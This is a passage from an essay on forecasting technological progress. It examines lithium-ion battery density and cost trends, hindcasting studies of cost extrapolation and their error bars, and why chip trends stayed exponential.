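Within the lithium-ion era, assuming steady growth gives fairly accurate forecasts. A forecaster who took 250 Wh/kg in 2018 and added 4.3% a year would have predicted 350 Wh/kg for 2026, almost exactly the figure for Nigel's best cell. Some of that accuracy is luck, since Kaschmitter's figure for 2011 and Ziegler and Trancik's for 2018 differ by only 10 Wh/kg, which implies growth of about 0.6% a year. In *China Pushes Ahead in Battery Technology Race*, Holland (2025) finds that the energy density of nickel-based cells in electric cars has reached a plateau. The recent gain in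 the best cells also relied on adding silicon.

The idea that battery energy density grows in spurts is partly right, but it overstates the importance of a new chemistry's arrival. Lithium-ion mattered mostly because it left so much room for improvement. Sony's first lithium-ion cells stored at most about twice as much energy per kilogram as nickel-metal hydride cells, and perhaps no more than the best of them. Refinement over the next 35 years then multiplied lithium-ion's energy density by three or four.

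The growth may not even have been exponential. Kaschmitter's slides show the capacity of the 18650 cell, a standard cylinder 18 millimetres wide and 65 long, rising by about 100 mAh a year, which is 10% for a 1,000 mAh cell but only 3% for a 3,400 mAh one. Extending Kaschmitter's energy density figures for 1992 and 2011 to 2026 gives 351 Wh/kg if density grows by a constant amount each year and 479 Wh/kg if it grows by a constant percentage. The constant-amount projection is much more accurate. With Ziegler and Trancik's figures, the constant-percentage projection is more accurate, at 350 Wh/kg compared with 300 Wh/kg for a constant amount.

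The energy density of lithium-ion cells has doubled only about twice, which is too few times to determine the shape of the growth curve when sources disagree about the starting point. Memory chips had gone through 26 doublings by 1995. At the overall pace METR reports, AI time horizons double about 13 times in seven years, which is far too many to mistake for linear growth but doesn't rule out an S-curve.

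### Schlachter's argument

Fred Schlachter argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2013 that batteries have no Moore's law. In the central passage, which Scientific American quotes, he notes that a D cell stores more energy than an AA cell. A large transistor, however, holds no more information than a small one, so chipmakers could keep shrinking transistors without reducing the information each one held. In an iron-phosphate battery, every stored electron needs its own unit of iron phosphate, and better manufacturing can't reduce that unit's mass. The voltage is also fixed, so Schlachter thought only a different chemistry could significantly improve energy density.

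Kaschmitter's slides include a Department of Energy goal of about 1,000 Wh/kg by 2017, which would have required energy density to double roughly every three years from its 2011 level. Leading cells stored about 250 Wh/kg in 2018.

Later progress has supported Schlachter's view of the pace. The energy density of the best cells rose 46% from 2011 to 2026, whereas doubling every two years would have produced about a 180-fold increase. Schlachter's conclusion that a significant improvement needs a new chemistry has held up less well, though this depends on what counts as new. Manufacturers have raised the nickel content of positive electrodes and mixed silicon into negative ones. Soliman and Prieto still describe today's chemistry as essentially unchanged since Sony's in 1991, because lithium ions still move into and out of solid hosts.

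Engineers also made large gains without changing the chemistry. Cells filled only 35–40% of the volume of a standard pack, according to Frith and colleagues. From 2020, manufacturers began leaving out the modules that used to group the cells. In one such design, the cells fill 64% of the volume, so the same cells give 60–80% more energy per litre of pack. This is similar to the cleverness that Moore credited in 1975, and it also runs out, because even a pack filled entirely with cells would hold only 56% more energy than this design.

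Cells have less room for improvement than packs once had. Nigel puts the best iron-phosphate cell in production at 230 Wh/kg, which is already 62% of the theoretical maximum of 370 Wh/kg. Even a cell with no case, foils or electrolyte would store only about 1.6 times as much energy per kilogram, well short of another doubling.

The ceiling for nickel-rich cells is higher but harder to determine. The same calculation for NMC811, a common nickel-rich material, paired with graphite at 3.7 volts gives about 585 Wh/kg. As *Understanding Degradation in Single-Crystalline Ni-Rich Li-Ion Battery Cathodes* points out, a theoretical capacity of this kind assumes that the material is stable after giving up all its lithium, as iron phosphate is. Nickel-rich materials degrade, so manufacturers limit how far they charge them. Nigel expects conventional nickel-based cells to struggle to pass 400 Wh/kg.

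A different chemistry would raise the limit, as Schlachter said, and chemists have known the obvious candidate, a negative electrode of pure lithium, for half a century. It holds about 3,860 mAh per gram, ten times as much as graphite. According to *Silicon Anodes for Next‐Generation Li‐Ion Batteries*, Exxon's Stanley Whittingham patented a lithium-metal design in 1977, and Moli Energy was selling lithium-metal batteries by the late 1980s. But the lithium can grow needles that short-circuit the cell, and safety problems led to recalls. Sony's carbon electrode had a much lower capacity but made the battery safe enough to sell. A chemistry with a higher theoretical limit may therefore be unusable for decades.

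### Prices fell much faster

Schlachter's argument concerns energy per kilogram and doesn't apply to cost per kilogram. Ziegler and Trancik combined 25 price series and found that the inflation-adjusted price per kilowatt-hour of lithium-ion cells fell about 97% between 1991 and 2018. From 1992 to 2016 it fell 13% a year, halving about every five years.

The price of batteries per kilowatt-hour fell by 97%, or about 33-fold. Greater energy density explains part of this, but density rose only about threefold, so the price per kilogram must also have fallen roughly tenfold. One reason was cheaper ingredients. The active material in Sony's first positive electrodes was 60% cobalt by weight, compared with 6% in NMC811. Frith and colleagues calculate that this change reduced the cost of raw materials from $135 to $54 per kilowatt-hour at January 2022 prices. Production also grew enormously, and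 Ziegler and Trancik find a Wright's law learning rate of 20%.

Ziegler and Trancik also show how much the choice of data can matter. Earlier studies had put the annual price fall between 8.8% and 29%. Simple extrapolation of the price data behind those studies gave dates between 2009 and 2027 for cells to reach $75 per kilowatt-hour, and between 2015 and 2042 for $20. Even within Ziegler and Trancik's own single series, choosing different years could produce very different learning rates.

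They also combined price and size by multiplying the price of a kilowatt-hour of storage by its volume. This measure improved by 17% a year. They acknowledge that giving the two equal weight is arbitrary, but the result suggests that prices might have fallen faster if makers of phones and cars had not also wanted small batteries. Batteries for the power grid may provide a test, since they don't need to be small.

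More recent prices come from the annual survey by BloombergNEF, an energy research firm. *New Record Lows for Battery Prices* (McKerracher, 2025) reports that the average pack price fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025. That is a fall of 16% a year, or a halving every four years. The firm expected a further 3% fall in 2026, to $105, according to *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (EVXL, 2025).

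Lithium-ion battery pack prices instead rose 5% in 2026, to $117 per kilowatt-hour (Kothari, *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up*, 1 December 2026). The increase is measured from a restated 2025 price of $111, which presumably allows for inflation (EconoTimes, *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026*, 2026). It was only the second annual rise since the survey's data begin in 2010, after one in 2022. Tariffs and more local production pushed North American prices up 16%, and strong demand raised the price of packs for stationary storage by 23%. The price of electric vehicle packs rose only 2%. BloombergNEF still expects prices to fall over the long run, but more gradually.

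One bad year is weak evidence against a trend that has run since 1991. A better reason for caution is that some of the earlier fall in prices may not have been real progress. Many producers of positive electrode materials have been selling at a loss since 2023, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). Those materials account for 25–30% of the cost of an iron-phosphate cell, so cell prices may have to rise when the losses end. McKerracher disputes that squeezed profits explain the fall, pointing to continued innovation and more efficient production. Both can be true, since most of the fall came before the recent losses.

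### Why a weaker chemistry spread

Battery buyers consider more than energy density. The latest iron-phosphate cells store up to 205 Wh/kg, compared with 265 for nickel-manganese-cobalt (NMC) cells, according to the IEA. Yet iron phosphate's share of electric-vehicle batteries grew from nearly 50% in 2024 to over 55% in 2025. Iron-phosphate packs cost over 40% less per kilowatt-hour on average, though part of that gap exists because so many of them are used in stationary storage, where density matters less.

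Pack design made the trade possible by closing most of the gap in energy density between iron-phosphate and nickel-rich cells. Iron phosphate tolerates heat well, so manufacturers can build large cells of 300–1,000 Wh and place them directly in the pack, without modules. Some carmakers prefer nickel-rich cells of under 20 Wh, because it is easier to stop a fire in one from spreading to the rest. Frith and colleagues' iron-phosphate cell stores 330 Wh/L, about half the 650 Wh/L of a good nickel-rich cell. The nickel-rich cells would give 230–260 Wh/L in a standard pack, where cells fill 35–40% of the volume, while the iron-phosphate pack without modules reaches 210 Wh/L.

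A trend line through the best cells does not show this shift. Record energy density can keep rising while the typical new battery stores less energy per kilogram than the one it replaces, because once a car has enough range, many buyers prefer a lower price to more range.

### The best cells of 2025 and 2026

The battery records often reported in the news describe products at very different stages. The highest figure for a mass-produced cell in an electric-car format is 381 Wh/kg. ProLogium (2026), a Taiwanese manufacturer, announced in September that it had begun mass production of a cell with that density and 903 Wh/L, and the testing organisation TÜV validated the energy density. The cell is solid-state, meaning that its electrolyte is solid instead of liquid. Earlier in the year, the IEA still counted fully solid cells as prototypes. Sodium-ion cells, which need no lithium, have reached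 175 Wh/kg and are entering large-scale production.

Car-sized batteries in the range of 450–500 Wh/kg are all still pre-production samples, according to Nigel. CATL, the world's largest battery maker, has moved up to 20 Ah solid-state cells and is aiming for 500 Wh/kg (Johnson, 2026, *CATL pushes ahead with 20 Ah solid-state EV batteries*), but it rates the technology only four out of nine (Popa, 2026, *China wants solid-state batteries in use by 2030*). BYD plans to sell its first car with a fully solid battery from 2027, and Toyota by 2028. The IEA expects such batteries to stay in premium products until the early 2030s.

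Such plans have a poor record. General Motors nearly invested in Envia, a spin-out from an American national laboratory, but failed to reproduce its results. Dyson bought the solid-state company Sakti3 for $90 million in 2015 and wrote off the investment three years later. More recently, a cell from Donut Lab reached 409 Wh/kg in an outside test. The company had promised to have its battery in production vehicles in the first quarter of 2026, but by September no production electric vehicle had it (Lambert, 2026, *Donut Lab hits 409 Wh/kg in battery lab test*).

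Laboratory results are higher still. Space Daily's *A 2025 solid-state lithium–sulfur study hit about 505 Wh/kg* (2026) also describes a cell from Tsinghua University at 604 Wh/kg, and warns that neither figure would carry over to a whole pack. Some solid-state and lithium-metal cells, for example, work only under pressure, and *Engineering constraints in rechargeable batteries from material performance to full cell validation* assigns the clamps to the module or pack, so the cell's weight excludes them.

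Tests of new materials are even further from a product. Frith and colleagues estimate that a typical laboratory coin cell contains over 30 grams of electrolyte per ampere-hour, compared with about 1 gram per ampere-hour in a cell from a Volkswagen ID.3. At 3.7 volts, that much electrolyte would keep the coin cell below about 125 Wh/kg, however good its electrodes were.

Nigel's projections to 2035 combine past trends, the practical limits of each chemistry and published targets. The growth rates below follow from the midpoints.

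| Cell type | Best in production, 2026 | 2035 midpoint (range) | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite with some silicon | 351 Wh/kg | 385 (360–410) | 1.0% |
| Next-generation cells for electric cars | 381 Wh/kg | 500 (440–560) | 3.1% |
| Iron phosphate | 230 Wh/kg | 255 (240–275) | 1.2% |
| Sodium-ion | 175 Wh/kg | 210 (190–230) | 2.0% |

On these projections, established lithium-ion designs would take about 60 years or more to double their energy density again. Growth close to the pace since 1991 depends on the next-generation cells reaching mass production at 500 Wh/kg. That would still be only 31% more than ProLogium's cell stores now.

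## How well past trends predicted later progress

Chips and batteries are only two cases, and people discuss them partly because their records are so well known. A better test of extrapolation is to make forecasts using only the data available at some past date, then compare them with what happened. Researchers have done this, called hindcasting, for several dozen technologies, nearly always for cost. Simple extrapolation worked fairly well for technologies that were improving, and its errors grew regularly enough for forecasters to put error bars on a forecast. The studies help much less in predicting whether a new technology will improve steadily at all.

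### Six formulas and 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues collected yearly figures for production and inflation-adjusted unit cost, in series of 10 to 39 years. At each date in a series, they fitted six formulas to the earlier data and forecast the cost in every later year. Moore's law predicts cost from the date alone, and Wright's law predicts it from cumulative production alone. Goddard's law uses annual production, on the theory that bigger factories have lower unit costs. The other three were a lagged version of Wright's law, a mixture of Wright and Goddard, and a mixture of Wright and Moore.

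A formula combining Wright's law (cost falls with cumulative production) and Moore's law (cost falls with time) fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it. Time and cumulative production usually rise together, so almost any weighting of the two can fit the data well until they stop rising together.

Of the remaining five laws, Wright's law predicted best, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did worse over short periods, and Moore's law did slightly worse over long ones. These differences were small. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws, so a forecaster gains little from choosing carefully among these five.

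The headline figure of "2.5% per year" for error growth applies to the square root of the logarithmic error, not to the error itself. This square root starts at about 0.17 and rises by about 0.025 a year. In base-10 logarithms, this gives a typical error of 9% after one year, a factor of 1.5 after ten years and a factor of 2.8 after twenty. A technology that gets 10% cheaper every year costs about an eighth as much after twenty years, so a forecast off by a factor of 2.8 would still get the direction and rough scale right.

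### Coal, nuclear power and solar panels

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) begins with three energy technologies whose costs changed very differently. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. Electricity from American nuclear plants became two or three times more expensive. The price of solar modules, in 2013 dollars, fell from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, and has dropped about 10% a year since 1980.

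Nuclear and solar power both came into use in the late 1950s, but only solar got cheaper, so new technologies do not always fall in cost. For several decades, expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

A sceptic could still ask why these trends should continue. Perhaps coal will become much cheaper over the next 20 years while solar becomes more expensive again. Judging how likely that is requires a forecast with realistic error bars, whose width depends on how the forecaster models departures from the trend.

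### Temporary errors and lasting shocks

The usual method is to draw a regression line through the logarithm of cost:

y(t) = a + μt + e(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is the yearly trend and e(t) is an error that is independent from year to year. If costs are 20% above the trend line this year, the method assumes that they will be back on it next year, apart from that year's error.

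A random walk with drift instead starts from the latest cost:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Each year, the logarithm of cost changes by an average amount μ, called the drift, plus a random shock n(t). The shocks are permanent, so if costs rise 20% above the old trend, the forecast continues from the higher level.

Nagy and colleagues used a regression on data up to 2009 to forecast solar costs. Costs had risen for several years, so the forecast began with a sharp one-year drop back to the trend line. Solar did become much cheaper in the 2010s, and the line was a decent guide. Across the whole dataset, however, Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short range.

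Regression also makes forecasts overconfident. If shocks last, they add up, and costs can drift far from any line. Regression then chooses the slope and level that best match the drift, so the points lie close to the fitted line and the trend looks more precise than it is. The forecaster then treats this small scatter as all the uncertainty.

### Deriving the forecast error

Suppose a forecaster has m past yearly steps and wants to look τ years ahead. The yearly shocks are independent and have standard deviation K. The natural estimate of the drift is the average past step:

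μ̂ = (y(t) − y(t − m)) / m

The forecast is y(t) + μ̂τ. The actual value will be y(t) + μτ plus the τ shocks still to come. Subtracting one from the other gives

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + n(t + 1) + … + n(t + τ)

The future shocks have a total variance of τK². The estimated drift is an average over m past shocks, so its variance is K²/m, and multiplying the drift by τ multiplies its variance by τ². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add:

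variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from random future changes, and the second from uncertainty about the true trend. They are equal when τ = m, that is, when the forecast extends as far ahead as the data go back. Beyond that point, the second term is larger and the error grows almost in proportion to the horizon. A longer record reduces only the second term.

For a hypothetical technology with K = 0.2 and m = 6, the variance at two years is 0.04 × (2 + 4/6), or 0.107. The standard deviation is the square root of this, 0.33, which corresponds to a factor of e^0.33, or about 1.4. At six years the variance is 0.04 × 12, or 0.48, which gives a standard deviation of 0.69 and a factor of 2.0, so the actual cost would have about a two-thirds chance of falling between half and double the forecast.

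This assumes that the forecaster knows K. Six steps are too few to estimate K well, so the true range is wider. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by using Student's t distribution, which gives large errors a higher probability than the normal distribution does.

Shocks may also be correlated, so that bad years tend to follow bad years and the shocks accumulate instead of partly cancelling out. Farmer and Lafond model this by carrying a fraction θ of each year's new shock into the next year's step. For long records and distant horizons, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, correct for this by multiplying the variance by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). With θ = 0.63, the value that best matched Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, the variance nearly doubles.

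The table compares the error bands for the invented technology, calculated with the full formula for correlated shocks. The regression column shows the error a forecaster would report, on average, after fitting a line to seven yearly costs of a technology that follows the uncorrelated random walk.

| Years ahead | Regression line | Random walk | Random walk, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Factor of 1.2 | Factor of 1.4 | Factor of 1.5 |
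| 6 | Factor of 1.4 | Factor of 2.0 | Factor of 2.5 |
| 10 | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 2.8 | Factor of 3.9 |

Even without correlated shocks, someone forecasting with a regression would expect a ten-year forecast to be within a factor of 1.5 of the actual value, when the correct margin is a factor of 2.8.

### Results from 6,391 hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond tested the random walk model on 53 technologies. They based each forecast on only six years of data, to make as many forecasts as possible, and forecast up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula implies, but the mean squared error was about twice what independent shocks would produce, so they modeled the shocks as correlated.

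Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it reproduced the size of the errors. When they measured the correlation directly in each series, the average was only about 0.25. The higher value may therefore be compensating for other faults in the model, such as not accounting for trends that slowly change speed. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified. The wider bands from θ = 0.63 are still the better choice for forecasting because they matched the record.

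Several technologies in the data went through trend breaks, and the hindcast errors include the errors caused by these breaks. Farmer and Lafond conclude that such breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Forecasts also improved as they used more past data, up to 16 yearly steps, which suggests that rates of improvement were fairly stable. Beyond about eleven years ahead, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few series were long enough to test this.

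Technologies that improved faster also improved less steadily. In the table below, the first two columns of figures are Farmer and Lafond's estimates. The last two were calculated by applying the simple formula, with independent shocks, to the length of each record.

| Technology | Yearly change in log cost | Yearly noise K | Expected fall in ten years | One standard deviation at ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
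| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | 4,400-fold | Factor of 35 |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 150-fold | Factor of 2.4 |
| DRAM memory | −0.45 | 0.38 | 90-fold | Factor of 3.9 |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 2.7-fold | Factor of 1.7 |
| Primary aluminium | −0.02 | 0.08 | 1.2-fold | Factor of 1.3 |

Forecasts of DNA sequencing costs are very uncertain, partly because the record covers only 13 years. But the expected fall in cost is larger than the uncertainty, so a forecaster could be confident of a big improvement while having little idea of its size. Aluminium's price is fairly steady, but the likely forecast error is larger than the expected fall, so a forecaster couldn't be confident that the price would fall.

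Farmer and Lafond also forecast future solar module prices, starting from 2013. They estimated about a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. If shocks were independent, the same formula would give about 1%, so the correlation between shocks substantially changes the probability of unlikely outcomes. Their median forecast for 2019 works out to $0.45 per watt. Our World in Data's price for that year is $0.38, well within one standard deviation of the forecast, although the two price series may not match exactly.

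### Forecasting from time or from production

Lafond and colleagues repeated the exercise with 51 of these technologies, comparing forecasts based on time (Moore's law) with forecasts based on cumulative production (Wright's law). For the Wright's law forecasts, they used the actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would have to guess. Even with this advantage, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's law.

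Moore's law and Wright's law make the same forecast when cumulative production grows exponentially, as it usually does. If cumulative production grows at rate g while cost falls at rate μ, the exponent in Wright's law is μ/g. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimate μ at 0.121 and g at 0.318, which implies an exponent of 0.38. Estimating the exponent directly also gives 0.38. For transistors, the implied exponent is 0.86 and the direct estimate is 0.85.

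Annual production can be erratic, but cumulative production is smoother because one bad year has little effect on the total. Lafond and colleagues derive an approximate rule: the variance of yearly growth in cumulative production equals the variance for annual production multiplied by tanh(g/2), where g is the average growth rate of annual production. If annual production grows 10% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the standard deviation for cumulative production is only about two points. Cost trends plotted against time and against cumulative production will then look nearly identical.

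Erratic production would help a forecaster who believes in Wright's law, because seeing how costs responded to both fast and slow growth makes the exponent easier to estimate. Earlier studies cited by Lafond and colleagues reached different conclusions about which law works better. One found Wright's law far more accurate, while another found that costs kept falling exponentially even where experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially.

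The choice between the two laws matters if someone plans to change production. Under Wright's law, a government could make solar panels cheaper by paying for more of them, whereas under Moore's law it would have to wait for prices to fall. The correlation between production and price can't show which law is right, because low prices also increase sales. Forecasters must also decide what counts as production. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of equipment for making hydrogen from water, finds that projections with the same learning rate can differ materially depending on whether learning is shared across designs and regions.

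### Trends compared with expert judgement

Extrapolation may have large errors and still be more accurate than the alternatives. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested trend models and specialists' forecast ranges for energy costs against actual costs in 2019, at most ten years after the forecasts. The trend models came closer, and their ranges contained the actual cost more often.

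Both methods were too pessimistic. Their median cost forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account of the study by the research institute CMCC. Farmer and Lafond, by contrast, found slight over-optimism at long range. Six related technologies over one good decade are too small a sample to establish a general bias in either direction.

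The alternatives to extrapolating past trends failed most clearly on solar power. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, examined 2,905 projections of solar investment costs from the models that inform climate policy. On average, the projections had costs falling 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and none reached 6%. Costs actually fell 15% a year. Over the decade, that made solar 80% cheaper, compared with 23% under the average projection. Continuing the old trend of 10% a year would have given 65%, which is also too low but much closer. The modellers did not intend these projections as forecasts. Many of the models also set a minimum cost for solar, and actual costs repeatedly fell below those minimums.

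### Which technologies get into the data

The evidence for extrapolation is narrower than the number of studies suggests. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) searched for work that applied trend extrapolation to technology and narrowed an initial 5,498 articles to 25. The three main hindcasting studies all draw mostly on one collection, the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, and share an author, J. Doyne Farmer, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

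That collection largely omits failed technologies. Nagy and colleagues included whatever data they could find, but required at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data, which excluded products that failed sooner. Lafond and colleagues warn of a probable "strong sample bias" because the series come from published studies of learning curves. Researchers have little reason to publish a learning curve for something that never got cheaper.

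Farmer and Lafond narrowed the sample further. Because they wanted to study improving technologies, they removed 13 of their original 66 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, crude oil and corn. But they judged improvement from the whole record, so a forecaster halfway through would not have known which technologies would pass. Their results show how well early trends predict later ones among technologies that turned out to improve.

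About four-fifths of Farmer and Lafond's original 66 technologies improved significantly, but such technologies may be unusual. Way and colleagues say that the inflation-adjusted costs of the "vast majority" of technologies have stayed roughly constant. One of their examples is carbon capture, whose costs have not fallen in 50 years of commercial use.

Of the 53 remaining technologies, Farmer and Lafond classify 39 as chemicals, a category that includes some metals, and only four as hardware. Long series also produce far more hindcasts than short ones. By their counting rule, a 79-year series on American milk supplies 1,270 of the 6,391 hindcasts, about a fifth, while DNA sequencing supplies 28. The results did not materially change when Farmer and Lafond weighted every technology equally or left out a random half. These checks suggest that milk's large share did not drive the results, but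 they cannot correct for the absence of technologies that nobody recorded.

*A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) has a larger sample than earlier work but a similar problem. It collected 1,362 series and reduced them to 120 technologies. It forecasts how widely people adopt a technology rather than its cost, and includes only technologies that have reached at least 80% of their estimated ceiling. Wagenvoort acknowledges an inevitable bias towards historical successes.

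Replacing an exponential with an S-curve is risky, according to the same thesis, because standard fitting methods tend to put the ceiling too low, even when the data cover the first 30% of the curve. Solar power is still so close to exponential growth that Wagenvoort's estimate of its progress towards saturation ranges from 0.3% to 14%.

### Cost is not performance

Almost all the hindcasts concern cost. Researchers chose it largely because the data are available and it lets them compare products as different as beer and transistors, but it is a crude measure of progress. A television today does far more than one from 1960, and a transistor is now a different object from those Moore counted in 1959. Someone who tracks only the price per unit will miss these changes or mistake them for changes in price.

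A product's price can keep falling after its performance stops improving, because manufacturers can build larger factories or accept smaller profits. Lithium-ion batteries became cheaper much faster than their energy density rose, so accurately predicting their past prices from earlier data would have been no evidence that energy density could grow at the same pace.

A forecasting method with a good record can still fail when the technology changes. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) warns that any formula for a technology's costs is likely to fail when the technology changes substantially. Farmer and Lafond note that the cost of building coal plants fell for much of the twentieth century and then began to rise around 1980. The random walk model allows for lasting shocks, but it assumes a constant drift, so it cannot represent a drift that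 changes sign.

AI forecasters mostly extrapolate trends in performance on tasks that change as the systems improve. Cost hindcasts, which test forecasting methods on past cost data, give them a tested way to calculate error bars, but don't measure how often this kind of performance trend correctly predicts later progress.

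## Why some trends stay exponential and others bend

Farmer and Lafond's random walk assumes that a technology improves at a constant average rate, but it does not explain why the rate would be constant. Researchers have proposed several explanations. Manufacturers may learn from production, put more into research each year, or work to a shared timetable. New technologies may replace old ones that are reaching their limits, or one design may keep working better as it gets smaller. Chips have had all of these advantages, while batteries have had only some of them.

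### Learning from production

People usually read Wright's law as cause and effect: as a factory makes more of something, its staff find cheaper ways to make it. But cheaper products also sell better, so falling costs can cause rising production. In a model by the economist William Nordhaus, an analyst who plots cost against cumulative production will measure the exponent

b_measured = (a + b·d) / (d + a·ε)

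Here b is the true effect of experience, a is the yearly fall in cost from everything else, d is how fast demand would grow at a constant price, and ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls 1%. Suppose experience has no effect (b = 0), cost falls 5% a year because of advances in other industries, demand would grow 10% a year at a constant price, and ε is 1. The measured exponent is then 0.05/0.15, or 0.33, which corresponds to a learning rate of 21%. That is about the same as the rate for solar panels, even though experience did nothing to lower the cost in this example.

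*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) examines American military production during the Second World War because price hardly affected demand. The official criteria for awarding contracts included price in 1940, but by March 1942 they no longer did, and speed of delivery came first. Output also rose and fell abruptly, whereas in peacetime cumulative production tends to grow so smoothly that its effect on costs can't be separated from the effect of time. Ford started making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had cut production sharply by the following spring. Labour hours per car kept falling even as output dropped.

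The table gives results from three wartime datasets. The learning rates follow from the estimated exponents, after allowing for steady improvement over time unrelated to production.

| Measure of cost | Series | Learning rate | Share of cost decline due to time alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 152 | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost of all kinds of military products | 523 | 4% | 60% |
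| Contract prices, by branch of the War Department | 7 | 7% | 54% |

Experience and time therefore mattered about equally. Our World in Data cites this study when it credits cumulative experience with the fall in prices, but it omits the effect of time. The contract-price result is also fragile, because the effect of experience disappears once each branch can have its own time trend. "Experience" here covers anything that grows with production, including research, because the researchers found no monthly research figures for individual products. Wartime factories also mostly made fixed designs, while solar panels and batteries have changed as they got cheaper.

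Studies of single products had already raised doubts about learning by doing. At Boeing's Seattle bomber plant, productivity stopped improving when production slowed, and in better data on the Liberty cargo ships, extra machinery accounted for most of the apparent learning. Ilzetzki's *Learning by necessity* found that larger orders raised productivity in wartime aircraft plants, but mainly in plants that were short of capacity, where managers improved their methods, outsourced work and fought absenteeism. If pressure to meet demand matters more than repetition, orders placed with factories that have ample spare capacity will lower costs much less than Wright's law implies.

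Chipmakers learn from production too. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) found learning rates averaging 20% across seven generations of memory chips. But this learning can't be the main reason that transistors kept shrinking. In a 2015 piece for the Council on Foreign Relations, Varun Sivaram points out that chip production stopped growing exponentially around the end of the 1990s, and that transistors then shrank faster than their experience curve predicted. He concludes that Moore's law depends on time rather than production. But time alone doesn't shrink transistors, so something other than production must have been growing.

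### Rising research effort

Keeping transistor counts on an exponential trend required research effort to double every decade. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat a growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by the growth each one produces. They added up research spending at 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the wage of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. They assumed that transistors per chip doubled every two years throughout, so each researcher's contribution to the growth rate fell 18-fold, or by half every ten years.

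The size of the increase depends on what counts as chip research. The narrowest industry-wide measure gives an 8-fold rise and the broadest a 26-fold rise. Intel's research rose about 350-fold, but Intel was a young company in 1971 and accounted for 0.4% of the industry's total. Some of the added researchers may have duplicated one another's work. Even if duplication halved the growth rate of effective effort, which Bloom and colleagues call an extreme adjustment, effective effort would still have risen about 4-fold.

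Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the paper, questions whether ideas got harder to find at all. With steady two-year doublings, a chip in 2014 had about 3 million times as many transistors as one in 1971, so the next doubling would add 3 million times as many as the first, with only 18 times as many researchers. Measured by transistors added, each researcher had become more than 150,000 times as productive. This is a fair objection to the paper's title, but a forecaster extending a doubling trend is extrapolating a percentage growth rate, and sustaining that rate did take more researchers.

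More research doesn't guarantee steady growth either. Bloom and colleagues find that research effort across the whole American economy has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed.

### The forecast as a target

It is odd that dozens of competing companies increased their research at just the rate that kept the doublings regular. *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm, 2004) suggests that up to the 1980s Moore's law was a self-reinforcing expectation. Each chipmaker expected its competitors to release the next generation on schedule, so it planned to do the same, even if it would have preferred to slow down if the others did too.

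Chipmakers also depended on other companies for materials and machines. According to Christophe Lécuyer's *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Moore and his associates promoted Moore's law throughout the industry because Intel could not keep to it unless its suppliers did, and they set up industry roadmaps to fix the direction and pace of the work. SEMATECH, a consortium of American chipmakers that got half its funding from the Defense Department, held the first roadmap workshops in 1987, and the industry published a national roadmap in 1992. The roadmaps listed the technologies that the next generations of chips would need, set dates for them, and directed research towards the problems that seemed most likely to cause delays. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors' *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) included the doubling in its definition of a new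 node, which is a shrink to about 0.7 times the previous dimensions that halves the area of each component.

The timing gives some evidence that this mattered. SEMATECH adopted a plan in 1992 to introduce new technologies faster. The 1994 roadmap still scheduled new nodes three years apart, but the 250-nanometre node arrived a year early, and the 1997 roadmap then scheduled the next one two years later. Flamm calculates that if processing costs per unit of area stay constant, halving a component's area every two years instead of three makes its cost fall by 29% a year rather than 21%.

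Flamm doubts that anyone can tell how much of the acceleration the roadmaps caused. Korean and Taiwanese manufacturers were becoming serious competitors at the same time, and that alone was reason to move faster. The industry also kept up the faster pace when the 1999 roadmap projected a return to three-year intervals, introducing the 130-nanometre node two years after the previous one. The roadmaps probably did more to coordinate suppliers' timing than to set the pace.

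A target also has to be achievable, and the Department of Energy's 2017 goal for batteries was not.

### One technology after another

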